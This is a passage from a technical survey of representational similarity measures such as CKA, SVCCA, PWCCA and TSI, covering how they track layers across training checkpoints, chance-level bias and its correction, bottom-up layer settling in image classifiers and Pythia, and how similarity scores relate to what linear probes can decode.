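| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

SVCCA has two figures for convolutional networks, one from averaging the correlations and one from averaging their squares. Only CKA did well on these networks, but it had no such advantage in the same test on translation transformers with twelve sublayers each. The ranges for the transformers mostly reflect where in a sublayer the researchers recorded the activations, and PWCCA did at least as well as linear CKA at three of the four points.

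The strongest evidence for CKA over CCA comes from image networks, and the choice is less clear for language models. The test also compares layers across separate training runs. Layers are probably easier to match between two checkpoints of one run, because both start from the same initial weights.

### Following a layer through training

Many studies compare each checkpoint with the final one. Raghu and colleagues did this with SVCCA for every layer of two image classifiers and reported that layers near the input settled first. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) applied the method to language models.

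A curve of similarity to the final checkpoint always ends at 1, because the last point compares that checkpoint with itself, so it helps to add a second reference. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, compared each checkpoint of a vision transformer with the final checkpoint of its own run and with that of a run from another seed. They introduced the triplet similarity index (TSI), the share of input triples (A, B, C) for which both representations agree on whether A is closer to B than to C. It is about 0.5 for unrelated representations and 1 for perfect agreement. Similarity to the run's own final checkpoint rose from near 0.5 to 1. Similarity to the other run's final checkpoint also rose but stayed below 1, so part of what the network converged to was specific to the run.

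Two checkpoints can be equally similar to the final one and still differ greatly from each other. To detect this, researchers compare all pairs of checkpoints and draw the scores as a heatmap. For the four words, CKA gives:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Step 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each row of the similarity matrix compares one checkpoint with all the others. The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal is always 1. Steps 1,000 and 2,000 form a block of high similarity, and the drop at the block's edge marks a change in the representation's geometry. The number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of checkpoints, so comparing all pairs of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take 11,781 comparisons per layer.

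Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, drew such heatmaps for image classifiers, most of which they trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes over the training data. They distinguished three phases: learning general patterns, memorising mislabelled or unusual examples, and further change after the network fitted its training data perfectly. In encoder blocks 4 to 12 of a vision transformer, regions of high similarity in the heatmaps matched these phases, and the layers changed at about the same time. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the regions matched the phases only in some layers. They were sharper when the network was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

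The match with the first transition is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sharon and Dar found no clear mathematical rule for where memorisation begins and marked the boundary by hand with the help of the heatmaps. They placed the boundary of the third phase where training error fell below 0.001, a criterion independent of CKA.

Their heatmaps also showed that a change in the first layer of ResNet-18, trained with Adam, partly reversed. Late in training, the layer's representation was more similar to the untrained network's than to those at the best stopping points earlier in training. Similarity to the final checkpoint therefore need not rise steadily.

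### Chance similarity and its correction

Ideally, two unrelated representations would score 0. Standard CKA can be far above 0 for them if the inputs are few and the neurons many. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two layers with $p$ neurons each and $n$ inputs, it simplifies to $p/(p+n+1)$. With 2,048 neurons, this gives:

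| Inputs | Expected CKA of unrelated random data |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |

The neurons in real layers are correlated, so a layer behaves like a narrower one and these values are lower. SVCCA and PWCCA have the same weakness. When Soares and colleagues varied the number of inputs and dimensions of independent random data, all three scores covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

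The bias in CKA arises because the calculation compares every input with itself. These comparisons lie on the diagonals of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. They are never negative, so they add to the apparent agreement even if the representations have nothing in common. In the example, the diagonal entries for "cat" are 2 and 17. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero. Writing $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the resulting matrices and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it computes

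$$S(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two account for centring. Debiased CKA is $S(X,Y)/\sqrt{S(X,X)\,S(Y,Y)}$, which can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. The problem also affects language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), standard CKA between a model's averaged activations and another representation increased when random noise was added to the activations or when the pairing of inputs was shuffled. Debiased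 CKA did not increase in either case.

Debiasing does not remove all the bias from CKA estimates. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The paper studies a related distance that does have one, and whose square is $S(X,X)+S(Y,Y)-2S(X,Y)$. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when the activations are scaled.

Recording only some of a layer's neurons, as neuroscientists must, causes further errors. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that even debiased CKA has a biased denominator in this case. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found that recording too few neurons makes both CCA and CKA underestimate similarity. Researchers who study checkpoints can avoid these errors by recording whole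 layers.

Another remedy works for any score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeatedly shuffle the rows of one representation so that the inputs no longer match, and recompute the score each time. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if the original score $s$ is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.6. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, the shuffled runs must also use the best match, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

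Earlier work suggested that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. On 204 pairs of such models, Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

A layer's width and the inputs stay the same throughout a training run, so they cannot by themselves produce a trend in the similarity score. The score expected by chance can still drift if the layer's variance spreads over more directions during training, which is a good reason to debias or calibrate at every checkpoint.

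The number of inputs also affects how much the score varies from sample to sample. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between six vision models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images. CKA with a small-bandwidth RBF kernel varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

### Outliers and large distances

A few unusual inputs can dominate CKA because it gives more weight to high-variance directions. Soares and colleagues took 10,000 representations from a vision transformer and moved 2% of them in random directions. As they moved these points further away, CKA fell almost to 0. SVCCA and PWCCA fell less, and TSI remained high. TSI depends only on which distances are larger, not on how much larger they are, so an extreme point counts no more than any other.

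Dominant inputs also occur without deliberate interference. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) used CKA to compare all the layers of a 110-layer image classifier with one another at successive checkpoints. The heatmap of similarities showed some structure by the end of the first epoch, and its overall appearance changed little after epoch 20. But the inputs that dominated the blocks kept changing, and during the first half of training the representations in these blocks were quite unlike the final ones. The pattern of similarity between layers can therefore be stable while the layers themselves are still changing.

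The weighting can also hide changes. Soares and colleagues describe two tight clusters of points very far apart. Shuffling the points within one cluster destroys its internal arrangement, but CKA stays close to 1 because the distance between the clusters dominates. If a language model separated code from prose by a large distance, CKA over a mixture of both might barely change when the prose representations were reorganised. Computing the score separately for each kind of text would make such a change easier to detect.

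### Untrained networks

A high score may also reflect similarity that existed before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between two models with random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared transformer design makes untrained models similar and that training makes them less similar.

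They used standard CKA with only 800 inputs, so chance similarity may have inflated both numbers, though it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They also measured what fraction of each input's five nearest neighbours two models had in common, and the overlap was again higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. The chance level for this measure is only 5/799, or about 0.006, at any width, according to a formula from Gröger and colleagues.

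The size of the gap is less certain. Elsewhere in the same paper, trained models have an average CKA of 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, and the second figure is higher than that for untrained models. The comparison evidently depends a good deal on which layers and problems are averaged.

Two untrained networks can have similar representations without resembling a trained network. In image classifiers, Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA was much lower between trained and untrained networks than between trained networks. The most useful baseline for a study of checkpoints is the score between the run's own untrained and final checkpoints. If that baseline is 0.7, a score of 0.8 between the checkpoint at step 1,000 and the final one is only a third of the way from the baseline to 1.

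## Whether layers settle from the bottom up

Training adjusts every layer of a network at every step, but some layers may reach their final state long before others. Raghu and colleagues looked for this in two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a residual network. They trained both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to compare every layer throughout training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input generally came to resemble their final versions first and higher layers followed, with the exception of the very top layers.

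Neighbouring layers don't always give independent evidence of this order. Batch normalisation layers rescale the activations of the layer before them, and SVCCA ignores scaling, so the two looked almost identical under SVCCA. The residual network's skip connections add a block's input to its output, so the output of each block resembled that of earlier blocks.

Raghu and colleagues saw the same order in an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. But other researchers found that the lower layer of a two-layer LSTM settled slightly later than the upper one.

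### Freeze Training

Raghu and colleagues used their result to design a training method that takes less computation. In Freeze Training, layer $k$ of a convolutional network with $L$ layers stops updating after a fraction $k/L$ of the training time. With ten layers, the first trains for 10% of the run and the fifth for 50%. In the residual network, whole blocks freeze on a similar schedule.

Freezing the lowest layers saves computation in the backward pass, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, starting at the output and working down. The pass can stop at the lowest layer that is still training. The program must still run the inputs forward through the whole network.

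Raghu and colleagues report that the schedule reduces the computation needed for training, but they don't say by how much. If all $L$ layers need the same amount of computation, it removes a fraction $(L-1)/2L$ of the backward computation, which is 45% for ten layers. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total saving would be about 30%. The networks also generalised better than they did with ordinary training, averaged over ten runs.

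Later methods monitor a layer to decide when to freeze it. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes Egeria, which bases the decision on each layer's training progress. Some of these later methods don't freeze layers in order from the input. According to *TimelyFreeze* (2026), researchers have since observed that residual connections can make some later layers stabilise before intermediate ones.

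The success of Freeze Training seems to confirm that the lower layers had finished learning, but networks also tolerate the freezing of layers that have learned nothing. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured how much each weight contributes to the fall in training loss. Their measure, loss change allocation, multiplies a weight's movement in one step by the gradient of the loss for that weight:

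$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\bigl(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}\bigr)$$

A negative value means the movement reduced the loss. A layer's total contribution is the sum of its values over the whole run. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the first and last layers had positive totals, so their movements increased the loss overall.

Lan and colleagues then froze one of these layers at its random initial weights. Freezing the first layer made no difference to overall performance, because the other layers contributed less. Freezing the last layer improved performance. A network that performs well with a frozen layer may therefore have adapted to that layer, whatever state it was in.

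Training layers one at a time works badly. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) reports that test accuracy in two common kinds of image classifier stopped improving after about the third layer when each layer was fixed before the next began to train. It attributes this to lower layers overfitting to complex patterns, which the layers above cannot correct later. In Freeze Training, the upper layers train alongside each lower layer until it freezes, so they can still influence what it learns. Even if lower layers settle first, they may depend on the upper layers to reach a good final state.

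### The order of layers in Pythia

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, looked for the same order in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each layer of these models has two components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. In a standard transformer, layer $l$ updates the stream $x$ as follows:

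$$x' = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Diehl Martinez and colleagues recorded what each component added to the stream at step 0, at the closely spaced early checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps. They used linear CKA to compare each recording with the same component's output at the last checkpoint.

Earlier layers approached their final state faster at every model size. Larger models also settled sooner. After 20% of training, the average score across the layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest models. More of the later layers converged early in the larger models, while many layers in the smaller models reached their final state only towards the end of training.

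A different label-free method also showed earlier layers settling first, but much less settling overall. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer with a dictionary of reference activations and compares checkpoints by how similar their dictionaries are. In Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with the final checkpoint during the last third of training. No other layer did so before the end, and at the next-to-last checkpoint each layer was less similar to its final state than the layer before it. Whether a layer counts as settled therefore depends heavily on the measure and the threshold.

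### Effective rank

Diehl Martinez and colleagues also asked whether the layers that settle late use fewer of their available dimensions. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrix through which each component writes to the residual stream. If $\sigma_k$ are the matrix's singular values, which give its strength along different directions, the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

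A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, one direction dominates and the effective rank is about 2.6. Dividing by the number of dimensions, here four, gives a proportional effective rank of 0.64, which can be compared across layers of different widths.

Proportional effective rank was slightly higher in the larger models and levelled off early, while in the smaller ones it kept falling. To test whether high rank was linked to early settling, the researchers counted a layer as settling early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, and its weights as high-rank if their proportional effective rank was at least 0.95 at the end. They classified the gradients, which determine the weight updates, by a similar rule. The table gives the Matthews correlation between early settling and high rank, which is 1 for perfect agreement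 and 0 for no association.

| Rank measured on | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Attention gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| MLP weights | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| MLP gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, since the smallest model has only six layers and the researchers chose the thresholds themselves. Depth could also explain some of the correlation, because in the smaller models the later layers tend to lose rank during training and also settle last. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the relationship as purely correlational and propose raising the effective rank directly to see whether layers then converge faster.

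Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, and earlier work blamed the low effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each token. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this explanation. The researchers trained 108 small OLMo-style models, varying their size, amount of data and training settings. One had the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia model except in how its attention and MLP components were arranged. Pythia's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo-style model. When the researchers trained that model on less data with smaller batches, its effective rank became very low, but its loss still did not rise.

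Effective rank also depended strongly on the training settings. Larger batches raised it, and weaker weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) lowered it. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance. These results concern the unembedding matrix, so they don't refute the correlation that Diehl Martinez and colleagues found inside the layers. But they make it risky to assume that low rank slows a layer down, because the same training settings could affect both the layer's rank and its speed.

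### Layers that change together

The strongest evidence against bottom-up settling is in Sharon and Dar's heatmaps, where the layers of a vision transformer, unlike those of ResNet-18, changed at about the same time. Sharon and Dar attribute the difference to the strong effect of skip connections in vision transformers.

Pythia is also a transformer with skip connections, yet its lower layers settled first. The results probably differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Sharon and Dar recorded the output of each block, which includes everything that earlier blocks have added to the residual stream, so a change in the first block's contribution carries over into the outputs of all later blocks. Diehl Martinez and colleagues recorded only what each component added, which makes differences between layers easier to see. The studies also differ in data, tasks and length of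 training, so this explanation needs to be tested on a single model.

Sharon and Dar checked their CKA results with a second measure, decision-region similarity. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Train a new linear probe on a layer at each epoch to predict the image classes.
2. Choose three training images at random and take the plane that passes through them in the space of all possible images. Each point on this plane is a blend of the three.
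3. Apply the probes from two epochs to a grid of 2,500 points on the plane.
4. Repeat for 500 planes and calculate the share of all points on which the two probes predict the same class.

If the probes agree on 1,000,000 of the 1,250,000 points, the similarity is 0.8. Unlike CKA, this score depends on the task, because the probes learn from the labels used to train the network. Random variation in the probes' training can lower the score.

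When ResNet-18 was trained with the Adam optimiser, its first layer's CKA scores stayed high throughout, which suggests that the layer hardly changed. The layer's decision-region similarity varied more, so it seems to have changed in ways that mattered for classification. A high CKA score can therefore make a lower layer look more settled than it is.

The layer's late return towards its untrained state also appeared in decision-region similarity, but there it seemed temporary. The return did not occur with plain stochastic gradient descent, or when Sharon and Dar raised a constant in Adam from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01, which effectively stopped Adam from scaling each weight's step separately. It was also absent in ResNets with half or two-thirds of the standard width. So how even the lowest layer settles depends on the optimiser and the size of the network.

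### Learning at individual steps

Layers can learn at the same moments even if they settle in order. Lan and colleagues examined a three-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits and found, for each digit, the 20 training steps at which each layer reduced the loss most sharply. On average, all three layers peaked together at 9.4 of these steps. When they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps, the average fell to 0.4.

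This synchrony is at the scale of single training steps, whereas Raghu and colleagues looked at whole runs. Lower layers will still settle first if all the layers learn in the same bursts but the lower ones need fewer of them. The result rules out a strict sequence in which each layer starts learning only after the one below it has finished.

Billa found a top-down pattern in small transformers trained on tasks such as addition and sorting. The activations collapsed into a few dimensions during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. In all 32 combinations of task and model, the collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output. Billa measured this with RankMe, which applies the effective rank formula to activations instead of weights. For modular arithmetic in an eight-layer model, RankMe fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

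Billa suggests that these layers react first because they are closest to the loss, and takes the result as evidence against the idea that features build up from the bottom. But the depth of an early collapse is not evidence of when a layer settles, because the upper layers may react most strongly at the start and still be the last to reach their final state.

### Possible explanations

Until recently, many researchers expected the lower layers to learn more slowly because of the vanishing gradient problem. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the weights of one layer after another, so the gradient can become very small before it reaches the bottom. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) describes the faster convergence of lower layers as a discovery that contradicts this expectation.

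*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* systematically compared convergence speed across layers and found that lower layers tend to converge faster, an effect it named layer convergence bias. It proposed that lower layers have flatter minima, meaning that the loss changes less as their weights move around the best values. Their gradients are then more stable from step to step, so each update is a better guide to the next. It also found that lower layers tend to learn the parts of the target function that vary slowly with the input, while upper layers learn the finer detail.

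An earlier theory relies on the size of the gradients. In *Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights*, Dehmamy, Rohani and Katsaggelos (2017) studied networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They argued that under a common method of setting the initial weights, each layer soon begins to amplify the gradient along some directions. If each layer multiplied it by 1.5, the gradient would be about five times as large after passing back through four layers, so the lowest layers would change fastest. They did not expect this with sigmoid or tanh neurons, whose outputs are bounded.

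This theory fits plain gradient descent better than it fits Pythia, which was trained with Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so larger gradients don't automatically produce larger steps. This scaling would be less of a problem for an explanation based on the stability of gradients.

A lower layer might also stop changing because it has little training signal left, even if it hasn't reached its best state. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several explanations for bottom-up convergence, including that the gradients of the lower layers vanish as the loss falls. A similarity curve would look much the same whether or not the layer had reached its best state.

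### From similarity to learning

There are several problems with concluding from these curves that the lower layers finish learning first and the upper layers then build on them.

A layer can resemble its final version without having learned much. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* reports that some layers of large trained networks could be reset to their initial weights without hurting performance, and that many of these layers had barely changed during training. A layer that barely changed would score high on similarity to its final version even at the untrained checkpoint.

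The final checkpoint is also an arbitrary reference. If Pythia's developers had stopped training at 20% of the run, every layer would have scored 1 at that point, including those that scored 0.5 against the actual final checkpoint. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, creates a related problem. It falls over most of Pythia's run, so all the layers slow down whether or not they have more to learn. In most of their experiments, Sharon and Dar avoided this by keeping the learning rate constant. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints shows how fast each layer is changing without using the final checkpoint as a reference.

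The most serious problem is that an upper layer's activations depend on all the layers below it, so changing only the first layer's weights can change the representations in every layer. Suppose that halfway through training, each layer's own weights reduce its similarity to the final network by 5%, and that these reductions multiply from layer to layer. The first layer would have a similarity of 0.95 and the tenth about 0.60, even though their weights were equally close to their final values.

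Accumulated change therefore produces a bottom-up pattern by itself. It cannot fully explain the results, since the very top layers in Raghu and colleagues' networks broke the pattern. The training labels determine what the output should look like, which may have kept those layers stable. The same problem affects the Pythia study, since each component computes its addition from a residual stream that the lower layers are still changing.

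Researchers could separate changes in a layer's own weights from changes in its inputs by taking the layer from an earlier checkpoint and giving it the activations that the final network's lower layers produce. Any remaining difference in its output would come from the layer's own weights. A version of Freeze Training that froze layers from the top down would be another useful control.

In several image classifiers and in the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, the representations of lower layers tend to approach their final geometry earlier than those of higher layers. There are exceptions, which depend on the architecture, the optimiser and what the researchers measure.

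## What similarity scores reveal and hide about decodable properties

A layer can have a geometry close to its final one, as measured by CKA, and still lack a property that a probe will detect later. Its geometry can also change almost completely while a property stays decodable. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derived a mathematical link between similarity scores and probes that helps explain both cases. A probe finds a good linear readout for one set of labels, whereas CKA and CCA measure how far the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible sets of labels.

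### From one set of labels to an average

Let $X$ be a centred representation of $n$ inputs, and let $t$ be a target, a list with one number per input, such as 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. A linear readout multiplies the activations by a list of weights $w$ to produce $Xw$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\,t^\top Xw-\frac{1}{2}\,w^\top G\,w$$

The first term grows as the readout matches the target better. The second penalises large weights, and the matrix $G$ determines how. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights and the best readout:

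$$w^*=\frac{1}{n}\,G^{-1}X^\top t,\qquad Xw^*=K_X t,\qquad K_X=\frac{1}{n}\,XG^{-1}X^\top$$

A second representation $Y$ of the same inputs has its own best readout of the same target, $K_Y t$. The dot product of the two readouts measures their agreement on this one task:

$$(K_Xt)^\top(K_Yt)=t^\top K_XK_Y\,t$$

To average over tasks, Harvey and colleagues draw the target at random, so that each input's value has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with every other input's value. The average agreement is then $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)$, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. Scaling it so that identical representations score 1 gives

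$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}$$

The penalty determines which similarity score we get. Harvey and colleagues use $G=aC+bI$, where $C=X^\top X/n$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, $a$ sets the penalty on large outputs, and $b$ sets the penalty on large weights. If the penalty applies only to the weights, $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^\top$ and the score is linear CKA. If it applies only to the outputs, and the two layers have the same width, the score is the average squared correlation from CCA. Penalising both gives ridge regression, a common way to train a probe on numerical properties.

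The effect is easiest to see in one direction at a time. If the activations have variance $v$ along a direction, the best readout multiplies the part of the target that lies along it by $v/(av+b)$. For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, this gives:

| Penalty | Corresponding method | Multiplier at variance 100 | Multiplier at variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$, $b=1$ | CKA | 100 | 1 |
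| $a=1$, $b=0$ | CCA | 1 | 1 |
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | Ridge regression | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Reading from a weak direction takes large weights, which CKA penalizes, so weak directions add almost nothing to its score. CCA's penalty doesn't limit the size of the weights, so every direction counts equally. SVCCA also treats directions equally, but only those that pass its variance cut-off. A probe without a weight penalty can use a weak direction as easily as a strong one.

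The four words from earlier show the averaging at work. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the plural direction stretched fourfold and CKA was 272/362.7, or 0.75. There are 16 ways to label each word 1 or −1. With $b=1/4$, which makes $K_X$ equal to $XX^\top$, the two steps' readouts agree by these amounts:

| Labels | Number of labellings | Agreement on each |
|---|---|---|
| Singular against plural | 2 | 1,024 |
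| Cat words against dog words | 2 | 64 |
| One word against the other three | 8 | 272 |
| "Cat" and "dogs" against "dog" and "cats" | 2 | 0 |
| The same label for all four | 2 | 0 |

The average over all 16 is 272, which is the numerator of CKA. A probe would score 100% on both number and animal at both steps, but because of the stretch, number contributes 16 times as much to the agreement as animal does.

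Nobody would probe for most of the labellings in such an average. The labels of different inputs are unrelated, as in a shuffled-label control, so "cat" and "cats" are as likely to get different labels as the same one. With thousands of inputs, meaningful properties make up a tiny part of the distribution. Harvey and colleagues show how to use a more realistic distribution, in which similar inputs tend to get similar targets. The average agreement then becomes $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_tK_Y)$, where $K_t$ measures how strongly the targets of each pair of inputs covary. They also show that the agreement for the best and worst possible targets equals the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$.

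A researcher with labels for one property can skip the averaging and compute $t^\top K_XK_Y\,t$ directly. Sharon and Dar's related measure, decision-region similarity, compares the predictions of two probes for the same image classes. But agreement is different from accuracy, since two probes for a yes-or-no property can both be right 80% of the time and still disagree on up to 40% of the inputs.

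### A property in a low-variance direction

In another invented example, a layer has two neurons and training produces three checkpoints. $z$, $z'$ and the noise are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The property of interest, $s$, is 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, and is independent of $z$, $z'$ and the noise.

| Checkpoint | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
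| A | $10z$ | noise |
| B | $10z$ | $s$ |
| C | $10z'$ | $s$ |

Between A and B, the layer comes to encode $s$. A refit probe for $s$ goes from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. To compute CKA, let $X$ be the representation at A and $Y$ the one at B. With many inputs,

$$\frac{X^\top Y}{n}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{X^\top X}{n}=\frac{Y^\top Y}{n}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

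so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx 0.9999$$

The second neuron holds 1/101 of the variance, or 0.99%. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off therefore drops it and gives a score of 1, because what is left is perfectly correlated. CCA without the cut-off keeps both directions and averages their correlations, 1 and 0, to give 0.5.

Between B and C, the layer keeps $s$ but replaces everything else. Probe accuracy stays at 100%, and even a fixed probe that reads only the second neuron would still work. The only overlap left is in the second neuron, so CKA falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

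| Comparison | Probe for $s$ | CKA | SVCCA, 99% cut-off | PWCCA | CCA, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% to 100% | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 100% to 100% | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

CKA correctly shows that the distances between inputs hardly change from A to B and change almost completely from B to C. But a network can learn something new while CKA stays near 1, and it can keep what it had already learned even when CKA falls near 0.

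CCA without the cut-off gives 0.5 when $s$ appears, but it also gives 0.5 when $z$ is replaced, so the score doesn't show which of the two changed. With a cut-off, a small difference in variance can change the score substantially. If the first neuron held $9z$ instead of $10z$, it would account for 98.8% of the variance. SVCCA would then keep both neurons, and its score for A and B would drop from 1 to 0.5, while CKA would still be above 0.999.

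### Variance and importance in trained networks

Trained networks store some properties in low-variance directions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of 32 yes-or-no inputs, with a separate output for each property. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one slowly, but by the end they computed both perfectly on new examples.

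In the layer before the output, however, the easy property accounted for far more of the variance. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that in a network of this kind, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two highest-variance directions of one network's layer, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy property, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. The network needed at least four directions to exceed chance on the hard property.

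The hard property was at least as important to the output as the other property, despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about either property, without affecting its answer about the other, by moving the activations along that property's direction. The hard property required a smaller shift.

Their training curves suggest a further problem for studies of checkpoints. The variance due to the easy property kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard property was improving fastest. A similarity score computed over those steps would probably reflect mostly the easy property, which the networks had already learned.

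Learning order explains part of the imbalance. When the researchers trained networks on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated. Easy properties also don't always dominate. In one set of experiments, an object's shape accounted for the most variance in residual networks' representations, although the networks learned shape more slowly than colour or texture.

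Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect on representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA that compares the distances between inputs. Two networks that both computed a pair of hard properties scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones.

CKA has the same weakness on language models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of lowest variance, and retrained a probe for the sentiment of film reviews as they went. The probe's accuracy was 80% on the full layer, and chance was 50%. They counted a similarity score as detecting the damage once, by that score, the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer of a BERT model trained from another seed.

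| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The Procrustes distance measures the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Harvey and colleagues prove that when this distance between suitably scaled representations is small, their best readouts must also be close on average. The readouts can also be close when the distance is large, if the difference is spread over many directions. Procrustes distance is more sensitive than CKA to weak directions, but it would not help much in the invented example, where the squared distance between A and B is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

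The difference between seeds is a high threshold for comparing checkpoints, because two checkpoints of one run usually resemble each other more than two separate runs do. A comparison within a run could therefore detect smaller changes. The experiment also removed directions artificially, whereas training tends to change many at once.

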